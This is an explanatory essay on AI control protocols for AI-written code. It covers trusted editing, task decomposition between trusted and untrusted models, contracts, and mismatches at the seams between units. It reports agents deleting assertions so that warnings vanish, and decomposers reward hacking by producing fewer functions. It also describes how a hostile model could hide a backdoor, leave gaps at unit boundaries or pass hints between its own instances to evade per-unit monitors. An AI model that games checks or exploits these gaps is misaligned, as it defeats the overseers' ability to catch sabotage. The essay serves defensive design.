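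Refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, is the nearest everyday equivalent to editing a sound program. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied 438 pull requests in which AI agents had refactored code. On average, each of the five qualities they rated, such as reliability and ease of maintenance, improved in 22.5% of the commits. Warnings from Pylint, a checker of general code quality, increased in 24% of the files and decreased in 20%, though most of the new warnings were about matters such as long lines. Warnings from Bandit, a security checker, increased in 4.7% and decreased in 3.5%. For Java, *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found small but statistically significant improvements in structure. So editing by an AI doesn't reliably tidy code or make it more secure.

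Almukhtar and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which many warnings had disappeared. The most common reason, found in 42 cases, was that the agent had deleted code. It had deleted an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition is false, in 16 cases and replaced one with a more dependable check in only 4. Such deletions are a risk when an editor is told to remove what the task doesn't call for. The payment task doesn't mention negative amounts, so an editor that took this instruction literally might delete a line that rejects them. The tests would still pass unless one of them used a negative amount.

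### Limiting what the editor may change

Models often change more than a repair needs. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put small faults into correct solutions to 400 programming problems, so that they knew the smallest repair for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often fixed the fault but also rewrote much of the other code. Training that rewards only correct repairs can make this worse. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a model trained this way got better at repairing, but its edits kept growing. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could also teach a model to make smaller edits.

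Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs the original and the "fixed" program on the same tests. If both pass and give the same outputs, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and accepts the original. Averaged over the five models, the filter cut the share of correct programs wrongly rejected from 55% to 16% on one benchmark. It would be a bad rule for trusted editing because the two versions of the payment function give the same output on every test, so the filter would keep the version with the backdoor.

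It is safer to limit the kinds of change an editor may make. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) sets such a limit for Dafny, a programming language with a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The proof needs annotations, such as a statement of what remains true each time a loop repeats. The language models that added these annotations sometimes also changed the program to make the proof succeed. In one example, a model changed a counter's starting value from *a* + 1 to *a*.

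DafnyPro uses the language's own parser (the component that reads a program's structure) to strip out the annotations the model added. It rejects the attempt unless what remains is identical to the original program. The model can't get a change accepted through persuasion, because no one has to judge whether the change was reasonable.

A trusted editor couldn't follow this exact rule, since deleting a branch changes the program's logic. A company could adapt it by having a parser confirm that the editor only deleted whole branches, or only changed one function. The edit to the payment function would pass. People could then read just the deleted branches, which would take much less time than comparing two programs. But an editor that can only delete couldn't rewrite the harmful rounding, and it could still delete a safeguard. A company might reasonably use the strict rule on most code and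 allow free rewriting where a backdoor would do the most damage.

### Editing or starting again

The company could also discard suspicious code and have the trusted model write replacements. Suppose that 60% of the trusted model's programs work (another invented figure). Replacing the most suspicious tenth would leave 87% of all programs working, compared with 89% if the company edits that tenth. Replacement would also remove all 8 backdoors in that tenth, while editing removes 6 on average. On these numbers, replacement removes two more backdoors but leaves 200 fewer working programs, which is a smaller loss per extra backdoor removed than if the company edited everything.

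The comparison changes if the suspicious tasks are hard. If the trusted model could do only 20% of them, replacement would leave 83% of all programs working. When the tests catch a failed program, though, the company can go back to editing the original.

Starting from existing code isn't always an advantage. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small models that saw their own failed programs with models that simply tried again. Seeing the failed program lowered the success rate by 6 or 7 percentage points for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and made no clear difference at 7 billion. But a trusted editor usually starts from a working program written by a stronger model, so starting over risks losing code that works. In *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025), models that redrafted their solutions corrected more of the wrong ones than models that refined them, but also broke more of the right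 ones.

It would make sense for the trusted model to try each suspicious task itself first, and to edit the untrusted model's code only if its own program fails the tests. It would then edit code only for tasks it had failed, where it is most likely to miss a backdoor or break the program. People may need to read those edits even when the tests pass.

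## One model divides the task into units and others write them

The trusted model may be able to write parts of a task even when the whole task is too hard for it. Factored decomposition separates those parts. The company can use different models as decomposer and implementer, which lets it decide which parts of the work an untrusted model does.

Researchers who study code generation divide tasks for another reason, to solve harder problems. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) trained language models to break competitive programming problems (short puzzles with automatic tests) into functions and write each one separately. Their work, done largely at Meta, shows how division affects a model's ability. It involves no hostile model, so its safety value has to be worked out separately.

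### The plan and the units

In DecompRL, the decomposer's plan is a list of functions. Each function has a signature, which gives its name and the types of its inputs and output, and a short description of what it should do. The body is left for an implementer. A plan for the payments company might look like this:

```
def convert(amount: float, currency: str) -> float:
    """Convert the amount to US dollars at today's rate."""

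def approval_limit() -> float:
    """Return the current approval limit in US dollars."""

def decide(dollars: float, limit: float) -> str:
    """Return "approve" if dollars is below limit, otherwise "hold"."""
```

Here "float" means a number and "str" means text. One fixed line then joins the units by passing the results of the first two functions to the third. (DecompRL has no such line. Its functions can call one another.)

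Decugis and colleagues write the probability of getting a particular plan and a particular set of functions as

π(D, I₁, …, Iₙ) = π(D) × ∏ᵢ π(Iᵢ | D)

D is the plan, and n is the number of functions in it, which is three here. Iᵢ is the code that an implementer writes for function i, so I₃ is one version of "decide". π is the probability that the model produces something, and the vertical bar means "given". π(D) is the probability that the decomposer writes this plan, and π(I₃ | D) is the probability that an implementer who has the plan writes this version of "decide". The symbol ∏ᵢ means to multiply the probabilities for all n functions.

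If one model wrote the whole program in order, the last factor would be π(I₃ | I₁, I₂, D), because the model could see the first two functions while writing the third. DecompRL drops I₁ and I₂ from that factor. No implementer sees another's code, so the plan has to include any details that must match across units.

Suppose the descriptions asked only for amounts in "US currency". A model writing everything in order might choose cents for the first function and would then use cents for the limit too. Two separate implementers who each chose dollars or cents at random would disagree half the time.

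Shao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation*, use total correlation to measure what a model loses by writing dependent parts of a program independently. Total correlation is the sum of the uncertainties in the individual parts minus the uncertainty in all the parts together. For the model writing in order, the choice of currency unit in each function, taken alone, has one bit of uncertainty. The two choices always match, so together they also have only one bit, and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Once the plan specifies dollars, nothing remains uncertain and the total correlation is zero. By this measure, separate writing loses nothing only if the plan settles every choice on which the units depend.

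### Thirteen calls and sixty-four programs

Because the implementers work separately, the developer can combine their functions in different ways. With k versions of each of n functions, the developer can assemble kⁿ programs from nk + 1 model calls, including one for the plan. Four versions of each of the three payment functions take 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 calls and give 4³ = 64 programs. These are less useful than 64 independent attempts, because each version of a function appears in 16 of them and a bad plan ruins them all.

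Whether this beats writing whole programs depends on how hard the problem is and how many calls the developer can afford. Suppose the plan is sound, each version of each function works with probability 0.3, and a program works if all three of its functions do. Suppose also that a whole program written in one go works equally often, with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. (These figures are invented.) With 13 calls, the chance of getting at least one working program is

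1 − 0.973¹³ ≈ 30% for whole programs

(1 − 0.7⁴)³ ≈ 44% for mixed functions

With only four calls, enough for a plan and one version of each function, division becomes less successful than writing whole programs. It succeeds 2.7% of the time, compared with about 10% for four whole programs.

The assumption that working parts make a working program usually holds for DecompRL. Decugis and colleagues examined 20 plans that had each led to at least one program that passed its tests. They found 893 combinations in which every function also appeared in some passing program. Of these, 34 failed, so parts that work elsewhere sometimes fail together even without hostile intent.

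The measured results change with the budget much as in the invented example. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, two kinds of training. One was DecompRL, and the other was GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which they used to train the model to write whole programs. They then tested both versions on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. A problem counted as solved if any program written within the budget passed all the tests. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

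| Tokens per problem | DecompRL | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 18% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 32% |
| 50,000 | 40% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 500,000 | 48% | 44% |

One DecompRL attempt uses about 4,000 tokens, because it includes a plan and eight versions of every function, while a GRPO attempt uses about 545. 5,000 tokens are therefore enough for one DecompRL attempt or nine GRPO attempts. At 500,000 tokens, DecompRL solves about 11 more problems than GRPO, but it leads the best of the other whole-program methods, which solved 46%, by only two points.

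The payments company would struggle to get even that lead. DecompRL tests up to 4,096 programs for each plan, which is practical only when tests are fast and good enough to pick out a correct program. Puzzles come with such tests, but most business software doesn't. The more candidates a company tries against the same imperfect tests, the more likely a faulty one is to pass, and tests that don't trigger a backdoor will miss it however many candidates there are.

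Dividing problems also made the model worse until the researchers trained it to do so. With about 4,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 14% of problems by writing whole programs and 11% by dividing them. Training raised the 11% to 18%. Decugis and colleagues think the untrained model did worse at division because models have mostly learned to write complete answers. Newer and larger models may lose less, but a model that writes good code may still not divide tasks well.

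### Four ways to assign the roles

Either model can take either role, which gives four pairings.

| Decomposer | Implementer | Who supplies the skill | What a hostile model could influence | What is left to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | The trusted model | Nothing | Ordinary bugs |
| Trusted | Untrusted | The trusted model plans and the untrusted model codes | The code inside each unit | Each unit against its description, and the joined program |
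| Untrusted | Trusted | The untrusted model plans and the trusted model codes | The choice of units, their descriptions and their connections | The plan against the task, and the joined program |
| Untrusted | Untrusted | The untrusted model | The plan and all of the code | The plan, every unit and the joined program |

If the trusted model both divides the task and writes the units, the company takes no risk of sabotage, provided that its trust is justified. This is worthwhile if division lets the trusted model do tasks that it would otherwise fail. The evidence for this is modest, because training the model on whole programs also produced most of DecompRL's gain over the original Qwen model, which solved 39% at the largest budget.

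When a trusted model plans and an untrusted model codes, the untrusted model gets a series of small, well-defined jobs, which should make it easier to monitor. The "decide" function receives two numbers, so any mention of account 4471 in its code would be out of place, and a monitor could flag it without knowing the company's payroll arrangements. The implementers also can't pass messages to each other through the code. But they can still behave alike because they are calls to the same model. Two implementers might both use cents because the model usually does, and a hostile model's calls could likewise follow a common habit without communicating.

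If the untrusted model only plans, the trusted model writes every line of code. The untrusted model can't hide anything in the details of the code, but its plan can specify the wrong behavior. If the plan includes an exception for account 4471, for example, the trusted model might well implement it. People could read the plan in a minute or two, much faster than a full program. But a plan is less detailed than code, so a reader has to notice what is missing as well as what is there.

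One plan that Decugis and colleagues print shows why a company should also restrict what a plan may contain. The problem was to find the next number whose binary form consists only of ones. The decomposer wrote the body of the main function, although its prompt prohibited implementing any functions. It also listed a function described as a placeholder "for any additional logic". Neither the code nor the placeholder did any harm, because the plan led to correct solutions. In a control protocol, though, code in the plan would be untrusted code that bypassed the trusted implementer, and a checker would have no standard for judging a unit with such an open-ended purpose. The company could reject the code automatically with a parser, but a person or a trusted model would have to notice the vague description.

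If the untrusted model both divides the task and writes the units, the company gets the full benefit of its skill, but a hostile model also has the most influence. It could use the unit descriptions to pass hints to the instances of itself that write the code. The company may still find short functions easier to review than one long program, but the division itself restricts the model very little.

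### The case for an untrusted decomposer

Planning may need a strong model more than coding does. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had one model write a plan and another write the code. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66.9% when it did both jobs and 71.1% when it planned and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B wrote the code. The difference is only about seven problems and may be partly luck, but using the smaller coder evidently didn't lower the score. Among weaker models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B solved 37.7% with plans by Qwen3.5-27B, while Qwen3-32B solved 27.4% without a plan.

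Models from different families also worked together reasonably well. Of 44 pairs that used different models for planning and coding, 27 did at least as well as the corresponding setup with one model in both roles. The researchers switched off the models' thinking modes, so the absolute scores may understate what the models can do.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) tested plans for CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Weak models wrote working code more often with a strong model's plan than with their own, especially when both models came from the same family. In DecompRL, training only the decomposer worked as well as training both the decomposer and the implementer, so Decugis and colleagues concluded that planning was the main bottleneck.

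If this holds more widely, a company could get much of the untrusted model's ability without running any of its code. But Wang and colleagues' plans were ordered lists of steps, and the coder saw the original problem and wrote the whole program itself, so it could correct a poor step. An implementer that sees only one function and its description is less likely to notice an error in the plan, whether accidental or deliberate.

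### The case for a trusted decomposer

The plan also sets the boundaries between units. It determines which data each unit receives and what a checker will compare the code with. If an untrusted model sets the boundaries, the company judges the code by a standard that model wrote.

Even a model with no hostile aims may divide a task in a way that is bad for control. As Decugis and colleagues trained their decomposers to solve more problems, the plans contained fewer and fewer functions. In the extreme case, a plan has one function, and its implementer writes the entire program. The researchers regard this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. When they tried rewarding the model for the number of functions, it learned to exploit that reward too. Training that rewards only working code doesn't reward a decomposer for preserving a separation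 that matters only for safety.

A trusted decomposer could be told to keep the account number away from the function that makes the decision. But it may divide the task poorly, especially for an implementer unlike itself. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, using small models that had to find a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. One task was to turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], which a program can do by subtracting 2 from each number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. A decomposer predicts the list that the next step should produce, and a second model, the solver, finds an operation that produces it.

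A decomposer usually learns by imitating reference solutions. Zenkner and colleagues also rewarded theirs when its intermediate list made the correct operation easier for the solver it was paired with to find. On one set of list problems, this raised the share of tasks solved from 66.5% to 73.6%, but the share of steps in which the decomposer's list matched the reference fell from 79.2% to 31.7%. The solver evidently worked better with some divisions that differed from those in the reference solutions.

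The method brought no gain on text problems where the fixed order of the steps left the decomposer no real choice of division. The same solver completed 94.7% of the list tasks when the researchers supplied the reference divisions directly, so the experiment doesn't show that those divisions were bad. With a larger pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, the method solved 69 of 200 tasks and ordinary training solved 61, but this was a single run.

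A good division depends partly on who will write the units. A weak trusted model might split a task into tiny steps that suit its own abilities but make a strong implementer's work harder. The company may also need to change how it divides tasks whenever it changes the implementer. Training the decomposer on an untrusted implementer's results would help it choose units that suit that implementer, but it would also give the untrusted model some influence over the boundaries. The company chose a trusted decomposer to avoid that influence.

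As a compromise, the untrusted model could propose a plan and the trusted model could revise it before any implementer sees it. This is trusted editing applied to a much shorter text than the code. The trusted model would have to understand the plan well enough to spot a bad boundary between units, but it wouldn't have to invent the plan.

### How much of the task an implementer should see

In the payments example, part of the protection came from the implementer of "decide" not knowing which account would receive the money. DecompRL doesn't offer this protection, because each implementer's prompt contains the full problem and the full plan. (The formula omits the problem statement for brevity.) A company that wants the protection has to withhold some of that information, which can make honest work worse.

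The clearest measurement comes from mathematics, not code. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) divided each problem into stages, such as listing the quantities and setting up the calculation, and gave each stage to a separate call of the same model. They compared a version where each call after the first received only the previous call's output with one where it also received the original problem.

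In a four-stage chain, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark when the later stages saw only the previous output, and 55.5% when they also saw the problem. It solved 79.5% in a single call. The 40.5-point difference between the two chains was the largest in the main set of tests, but most of the 20 models tested on this chain also lost accuracy. The longer prompt doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because on another set of mathematics problems, adding the problem with nearly all its words blanked out brought no gain. Showing half of the problem brought almost none, so partial disclosure may not be a useful compromise.

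These losses are probably larger than a company would see with code. Bu and colleagues don't know whether the result carries over, and the loss was smaller in all four comparisons they could make with a non-mathematical task. Their stages also form a chain, so one poor summary can deprive every later stage of something it needs. In factored decomposition, by contrast, a decomposer that has read the whole task writes a description for each implementer.

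In a three-stage version, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when an early stage's summary listed only the quantities and the question, but 7 points when the researchers told that stage to also include "every relationship stated between them". For the payment function, the fuller summary would give an implementer the amount and the limit, and also state that the company approves only amounts below the limit. So a company might be able to withhold the full task with a tolerable loss in performance if its descriptions are complete.

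Shao and colleagues tested a model that writes all the units of a program at the same time. When each unit carried a clear label from the plan, the model solved 14.2% of problems if it could see the other units' unfinished code while writing each one, and 13.3% if it couldn't. Without the labels and related training, the figures were 11.2% and 4.2%. Clear assignments thus made up for most of the loss from isolation. However, the model could still see the full task while writing every unit, so this result doesn't show how much performance a company would lose by hiding the task from the implementers.

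### Making the contract part of the plan

A contract is a more precise form of description. It states what a unit may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) trains a model to write a contract before any code exists. Each contract has an interface, which specifies how other code calls the program, and three kinds of condition. Preconditions must hold before the code runs, postconditions must hold afterward, and invariants must hold throughout. For "decide", they might be:

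| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Interface | Takes two numbers, dollars and limit, and returns text |
| Precondition | Dollars is zero or more, and limit is greater than zero |
| Postcondition | Returns "approve" exactly when dollars is below limit, and "hold" otherwise |
| Invariant | The stored approval limit doesn't change |

The words "exactly when" rule out an exception for any account. The precondition also means that some other unit has to handle negative amounts, which reveals a choice that the original description left open.

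Contracts can be wrong too, so the method has a model check them. The model keeps contracts it judges correct, repairs those it judges defective, and normally keeps those it is uncertain about. In a control protocol with an untrusted decomposer, it would be safer to send the uncertain contracts to people, because an error in a contract affects every version of the unit written from it.

Shao and colleagues use the word "contract" for something less demanding. Their contract lists the names that each unit defines and the names it needs from elsewhere, along with the unit's role and approximate size, but leaves out types and behaviour. Even so, it helped a model with 7 billion parameters solve 24.2% of 240 held-out problems, up from 12.5% for the original model and 15.0% for one trained on the same programs without contracts. It also reduced the time per problem from 62 seconds to about 8.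 A company could use a list of permitted names to easily detect a "decide" function that used the account number, but not one that compared the two amounts the wrong way round.

*Contract-Coding* (2026) applies the idea to whole software projects. Its contract assigns each module to a file, fixes the types of inputs and outputs, and describes the data that modules share. One agent drafts the contract and another audits it once before coding starts. The system automatically rejects changes that would break the types or create circular dependencies between modules. Agents can still update the contract during later work to settle ambiguities. This is useful when the agents cooperate, but untrusted implementers could use it to move the boundaries that the audit had approved, so the company would have to freeze the contract or audit each update.

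An agreed contract also doesn't ensure that the finished code follows it. In *AECP* (2026), an agent declares the interface of the module it will write, and the system turns the declaration into a stub, a placeholder with the right names and inputs but no behaviour. Other agents can then write code that uses the module before it exists. When the agent delivers the real module, an automatic check looks for signatures that differ from the declaration, missing attributes and placeholders that nobody replaced. If the interface changes, the system makes agents whose code depends on it look at the new version before they finish. These steps check a unit's form but not what it computes, so a "convert" function that returned cents instead of dollars would pass, because both are numbers.

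## Why units that pass their checks can make an unsafe program

A "convert" function that returns cents is harmless if the next unit also works in cents, but it can cause a wrong payment if that unit works in dollars. Someone who checks only one of the units can't tell whether the function is safe, because that depends on both. Contracts make the problem precise by separating what a unit needs from what it provides.

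### Assumptions and guarantees

Programmers who prove things about code write a contract as a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

{P} C {Q}

C is a piece of code, P is its precondition and Q is its postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-Agent*, give the example

{x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}

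where ":=" gives y the value of x + 1. If x is above zero beforehand, y is above one afterward.

A triple does not specify what happens when P is false. If the precondition of "decide" is that the amount is zero or more, "decide" meets its contract even if it approves every negative amount. Ding and colleagues explain that the caller must make sure the precondition holds, and the function must then guarantee the postcondition, which the caller can rely on.

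Now suppose that the result of one function, f, goes straight into another, g. Let G be what f guarantees about its result and A be what g assumes about its input. For the pair to work, three statements must be true ("⇒" means "implies"):

| Statement | What a reviewer needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| {P} f {G} | The code and contract of f |
| G ⇒ A | Both contracts, but no code |
| {A} g {Q} | The code and contract of g |

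The statement G ⇒ A is about the seam between f and g. Someone who reviews only f knows G but not A, and someone who reviews only g knows A but can't tell whether anything makes it true. Checking the statement may be quite easy, since it involves no code, but a person or program must have both contracts and be assigned to compare them.

If G and A are the same statement, the standard rule for joining two pieces of code applies: from {P} f {R} and {R} g {Q}, it follows that {P} f; g {Q}. But when a plan describes each function separately, the two statements may well differ, and then somebody has to show that one implies the other.

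Units can also interact through shared data. Suppose one unit reads the stored approval limit and relies on it staying the same while it runs, and another lets an administrator change it. The second unit must not change the limit while the first is running. A chain of ten units has nine places where one unit's result feeds the next, but if every unit shares data with every other, there are 45 pairs to compare.

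### Dollars into cents

Suppose the decomposer writes this plan for the payments task:

```
def convert(amount: float, currency: str) -> float:
    """Convert the amount to US dollars at today's rate."""

def decide(amount: float) -> str:
    """The amount is in cents. Return "approve" if it is
    below 100,000, otherwise "hold"."""
```

A fixed line passes the result of "convert" to "decide". The limit is right, because 100,000 cents is $1,000.

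When a payment of $5,000 comes in, "convert" returns 5,000. "decide" then compares 5,000 with 100,000 and returns "approve". Both units do what their descriptions require, but the program will approve any payment up to $100,000, a hundred times the company's limit. G is "the result is the amount in dollars" and A is "the input is the amount in cents", so G implies A only when the payment is zero.

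Testing the units separately won't reveal the fault. A tester can try "convert" with a dozen currencies and "decide" with 99,999, 100,000 and 100,001, and every test will pass. A type checker will also accept the joining line. Testing the joined program with the company's usual amounts, $999, $1,000 and $1,001, reveals the fault immediately, because the program approves all three when it should hold the last two.

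Real programs have many more connections between units than this one, and some mismatches are much easier to notice than others. If "convert" returned cents and "decide" expected dollars, the program would hold every payment of $10 or more, and somebody would probably complain the same morning. A mismatch that lets payments through without a manager's approval is harder to notice, because people who receive money they are owed rarely complain about a missing approval.

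Repairing the fault also takes someone who can see both units. The company can fix it by changing either unit, or by multiplying by 100 between them. But if the engineer responsible for "convert" switches it to cents while the engineer responsible for "decide" switches it to dollars, the program ends up with the opposite fault.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a mismatch of this kind on September 23, 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), software on the ground reported the effect of the orbiter's thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigation software read them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. Each error was small, but the firings happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected,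 and the errors built up over the nine-month flight. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars at its first closest approach. The actual altitude, calculated after the loss, was 57 km, and the orbiter needed at least 80 km to survive.

Unlike in the payments example, the contract was sound. A written interface specification required newton-seconds, but the ground software didn't follow it. A reviewer could therefore have found the fault by comparing that program with its specification, without looking at the navigation software. The investigators concluded that the project hadn't used the specification properly in developing and testing the ground software. They also found no sign of end-to-end testing, which would have run the software through to its final use. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) attributed the loss to this failure to confirm that the software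 met its requirements. So a company needs contracts that fit together and checks that the code follows them.

The navigators had some warning. In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the ground software's files, they could see that the data underestimated the firings. But most of the thrust was at right angles to the line between the orbiter and Earth, where they couldn't measure its effect directly, and they handled the discrepancies by email instead of filing formal problem reports. The orbiter calculated the same effects in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigation team didn't learn this until long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

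### What one function can't show

A function's safety can depend on neighbouring code for reasons other than units of measurement. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined functions from the datasets that researchers most often use to train and test vulnerability detectors. For more than 90% of them, nobody could tell from the function alone whether it made its program vulnerable. One function divides by a number its caller supplies, so it crashes if that number is zero, but every caller might rule out zero first. Other functions were vulnerable only because of the way the rest of the program called them, so pieces of code that a reviewer could reasonably accept one at a time can combine into a vulnerability.

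A newer estimate is somewhat lower. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions and asked whether that code was enough to reach the right verdict. The model judged that it wasn't for 99 functions (72%). The missing evidence was usually inside a function that the vulnerable one called (60% of these cases) or in the checks that its callers made (19%). The model also received a summary of each known flaw, which a reviewer normally wouldn't have, so reviewers may need the surrounding code more often than 72% of the time.

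The Linux kernel had a flaw of this type in 2025, which *VULPO* (2025) uses as an example. One function used text that a second function had prepared, without checking whether there was any. The second function returns nothing if the computer runs out of memory, but its signature doesn't show this. Small models such as Qwen3-4B consistently called the first function safe when they saw it alone, but the model found the missing check when it also saw the second function's code.

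Reviewing a unit by itself can also produce false alarms. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a short function that reads four bytes of memory without checking that four bytes are available. A model that sees only this function may report a bug. The function is safe if every caller first ensures that the bytes are available, but its source code doesn't state this requirement.

A good record at judging single functions also doesn't prove much. Risse and colleagues trained a simple statistical model only on word counts, which ignore the structure of the code, and it scored about as well as leading detectors. A company that picks a monitor for its score on a collection of single functions might get one that has learned which words tend to appear in vulnerable code.

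### How often honest models leave gaps

Incomplete descriptions cause many failures even when every model is trying to help. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) used 51 tasks that each required writing a class, a group of functions that share data. Two instances of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote about half of the functions without seeing the other's code. The combined classes passed 58% of their tests when the instances had full descriptions, and 25% when they had only the functions' names and types. A single instance that wrote the whole class passed 89% with full descriptions and 56% with only names and types.

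The problem is usually smaller than these figures suggest. Chacón Sartori told one instance to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries (tables that a program looks up by key), so that their choices would clash unless the description specified which to use. The single instance could also see the code that set up the shared data, which gave it an advantage. Calls to the same model without conflicting instructions would probably agree more often. But better descriptions reduce the problem without removing it, since two instances still did much worse than one when the descriptions named the data structures.

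In a further test, another instance tried to merge the clashing halves. When it had the full description, the merged classes passed 89% of their tests. Giving it a list of the conflicts without the full description made no difference. Similarly, if the payments engineers learned only that dollars and cents clash, they still wouldn't know which one the company wants.

Writing contracts that fit together is harder still. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, DafnyCOMP, to measure this. It contains 400 programs in Dafny, whose verifier tries to prove that code meets its contracts. Each program has two to five functions that use one another's results. In 300 programs the functions form a chain, and in the other 100 the connections branch without forming loops. A model has to write the functions' contracts so that Dafny can verify the whole program.

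On earlier benchmarks, which mostly involved single functions, models wrote valid Dafny more than 99% of the time, and their code passed verification more than 58% of the time. On DafnyCOMP's chains, the best model produced a verified program for only 2% of the tasks, even with eight attempts at each. Most models stayed below 1%.

A preprint with the same title by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) gives more detail. It covers the chains only and names 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. With eight attempts, they wrote valid Dafny for between 86% and nearly 100% of the tasks, so the models knew the language well enough. (The preprint reported 7% verification for the best model, which the conference version replaced with 2%.)

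The preprint also shows how a small omission in one function can cause Dafny to reject a whole program. In one example, the function "digitSum" adds up the digits of a number, but the model left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function needs an input that isn't negative. Dafny relies on the stated guarantee when it checks the next step, so it rejects the program even though the code of both functions is correct.

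The 2% therefore reflects the models' failure to write down the facts needed to check that the units work together. It doesn't mean that 98% of joined programs are faulty, since all the programs in the benchmark were correct and the researchers had a verified version of each before they removed the contracts. The failure is a problem for a company that wants its decomposer to write the contracts, but we can infer little from it about how often working units combine into a broken program.

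It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from combining the functions. If a model succeeded on each function with probability 0.58, and the functions were independent, it would succeed on three of them with probability 0.58³, or about 20%. The actual success rate is a tenth of that, even with eight attempts. But the researchers chose functions with fairly complicated logic, so each may be harder than those in the older benchmarks. In the preprint's analysis of 900 failures, 39% came from contracts that were too weak or otherwise didn't fit together. Another 22% came from contracts or proof steps that contradicted the code, and 14% from reasoning that broke down over several steps. The other 25% had causes such as invalid code and proofs that ran out of time.

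The preprint goes further and attributes this to the basic design of current models. Later results make that hard to accept. On DafnyBench, an older benchmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score for a single model rose from about 68% to 89%, and *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7%. Both results are for the easier task of restoring missing proof steps. *ConVer* (2026), which pairs an automatic checker with a model that writes contracts, comes closer to the harder task. It verified 82% to 96% of 45 C programs, depending on the model, but only 46% to 62% of a harder set. None of these systems was tested on DafnyCOMP, so the near-zero result there may already be out of date for a model working with a good checker.

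DafnyCOMP measures unintentional failures. None of the models it tested had a reason to leave out a guarantee, so the results can't show how often a hostile model would try to, or how often it would succeed.

### When the decomposer may be hostile

An untrusted decomposer poses a special problem because a model that might be hostile also decides how the checking is divided. Suppose the company assigns one reviewer to each unit to compare its code with its description. Each reviewer is responsible for the safety-relevant facts inside one unit, but nobody is responsible for those that depend on how units fit together. If a single unit converts the amount and compares it with the limit, its reviewer will see that the amount is in dollars and the limit is in cents. If the two steps are in separate units, neither reviewer will see the mismatch. The decomposer chooses between these divisions, and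 both are normal ways to write the program.

The decomposer also chooses what the descriptions leave out. Suppose the company's task requires that the program never pay the same invoice twice, but none of the descriptions mentions invoices. Each unit can pass its review, because no reviewer compares the code with that requirement. Someone has to compare the plan with the original task to notice the omission.

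Honest models leave out guarantees too, as the DafnyCOMP results show, but they don't choose which ones to leave out. Many honest mismatches stop the program from working, so users or tests soon reveal them. A hostile decomposer could choose mismatches that leave the program working. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 reasonable-looking plans has a dangerous gap that the company's reviewers would miss. An honest decomposer would then produce such a plan 2% of the time, but a hostile one that could recognise these plans might produce one whenever it wanted. The failure rate of honest models is therefore not an upper bound on the risk from a hostile one.

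Trusted monitoring won't help much if the monitor scores each unit separately. Both payment functions would rightly get low suspicion scores, and no way of combining those scores will reveal that one function returns dollars and the other expects cents. The monitor has to read the functions, or at least their contracts, together.

Even when somebody finds the gap, the company may treat it as an accidental security flaw and keep using the decomposer.

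A trusted decomposer doesn't choose unit boundaries to cause harm, but its choices could still cause harm by accident. A weaker decomposer may also leave more gaps in its contracts, and an untrusted implementer could exploit anything a contract fails to rule out.

### What division still offers

Dividing the task arguably makes sabotage harder overall, partly because small units are easier to understand. In a preliminary experiment, Ding and colleagues asked Claude Code to predict what short functions would return for randomly chosen inputs, and it was right in 438 of 444 cases. Nearly all of the functions contained loops, so predicting their results wasn't trivial. A reader who can work out exactly what a unit does has a good chance of noticing an exception for account 4471. But this argument assumes that the harm is inside a unit. If it is at a seam between units, a reader could understand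 every function perfectly and still not have checked G ⇒ A.

A reviewer who sees only one function can still say what would make it fail. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes CREED, a tool that gives a model a single function and prompts it to infer what the developer assumed, judge whether each assumption is reasonable, and state the conditions under which it would be false. One function cancelled a payment after checking that the request came from the right website and that the payment was still pending. CREED reported that one user of that site could cancel another user's payment, which was a real vulnerability.

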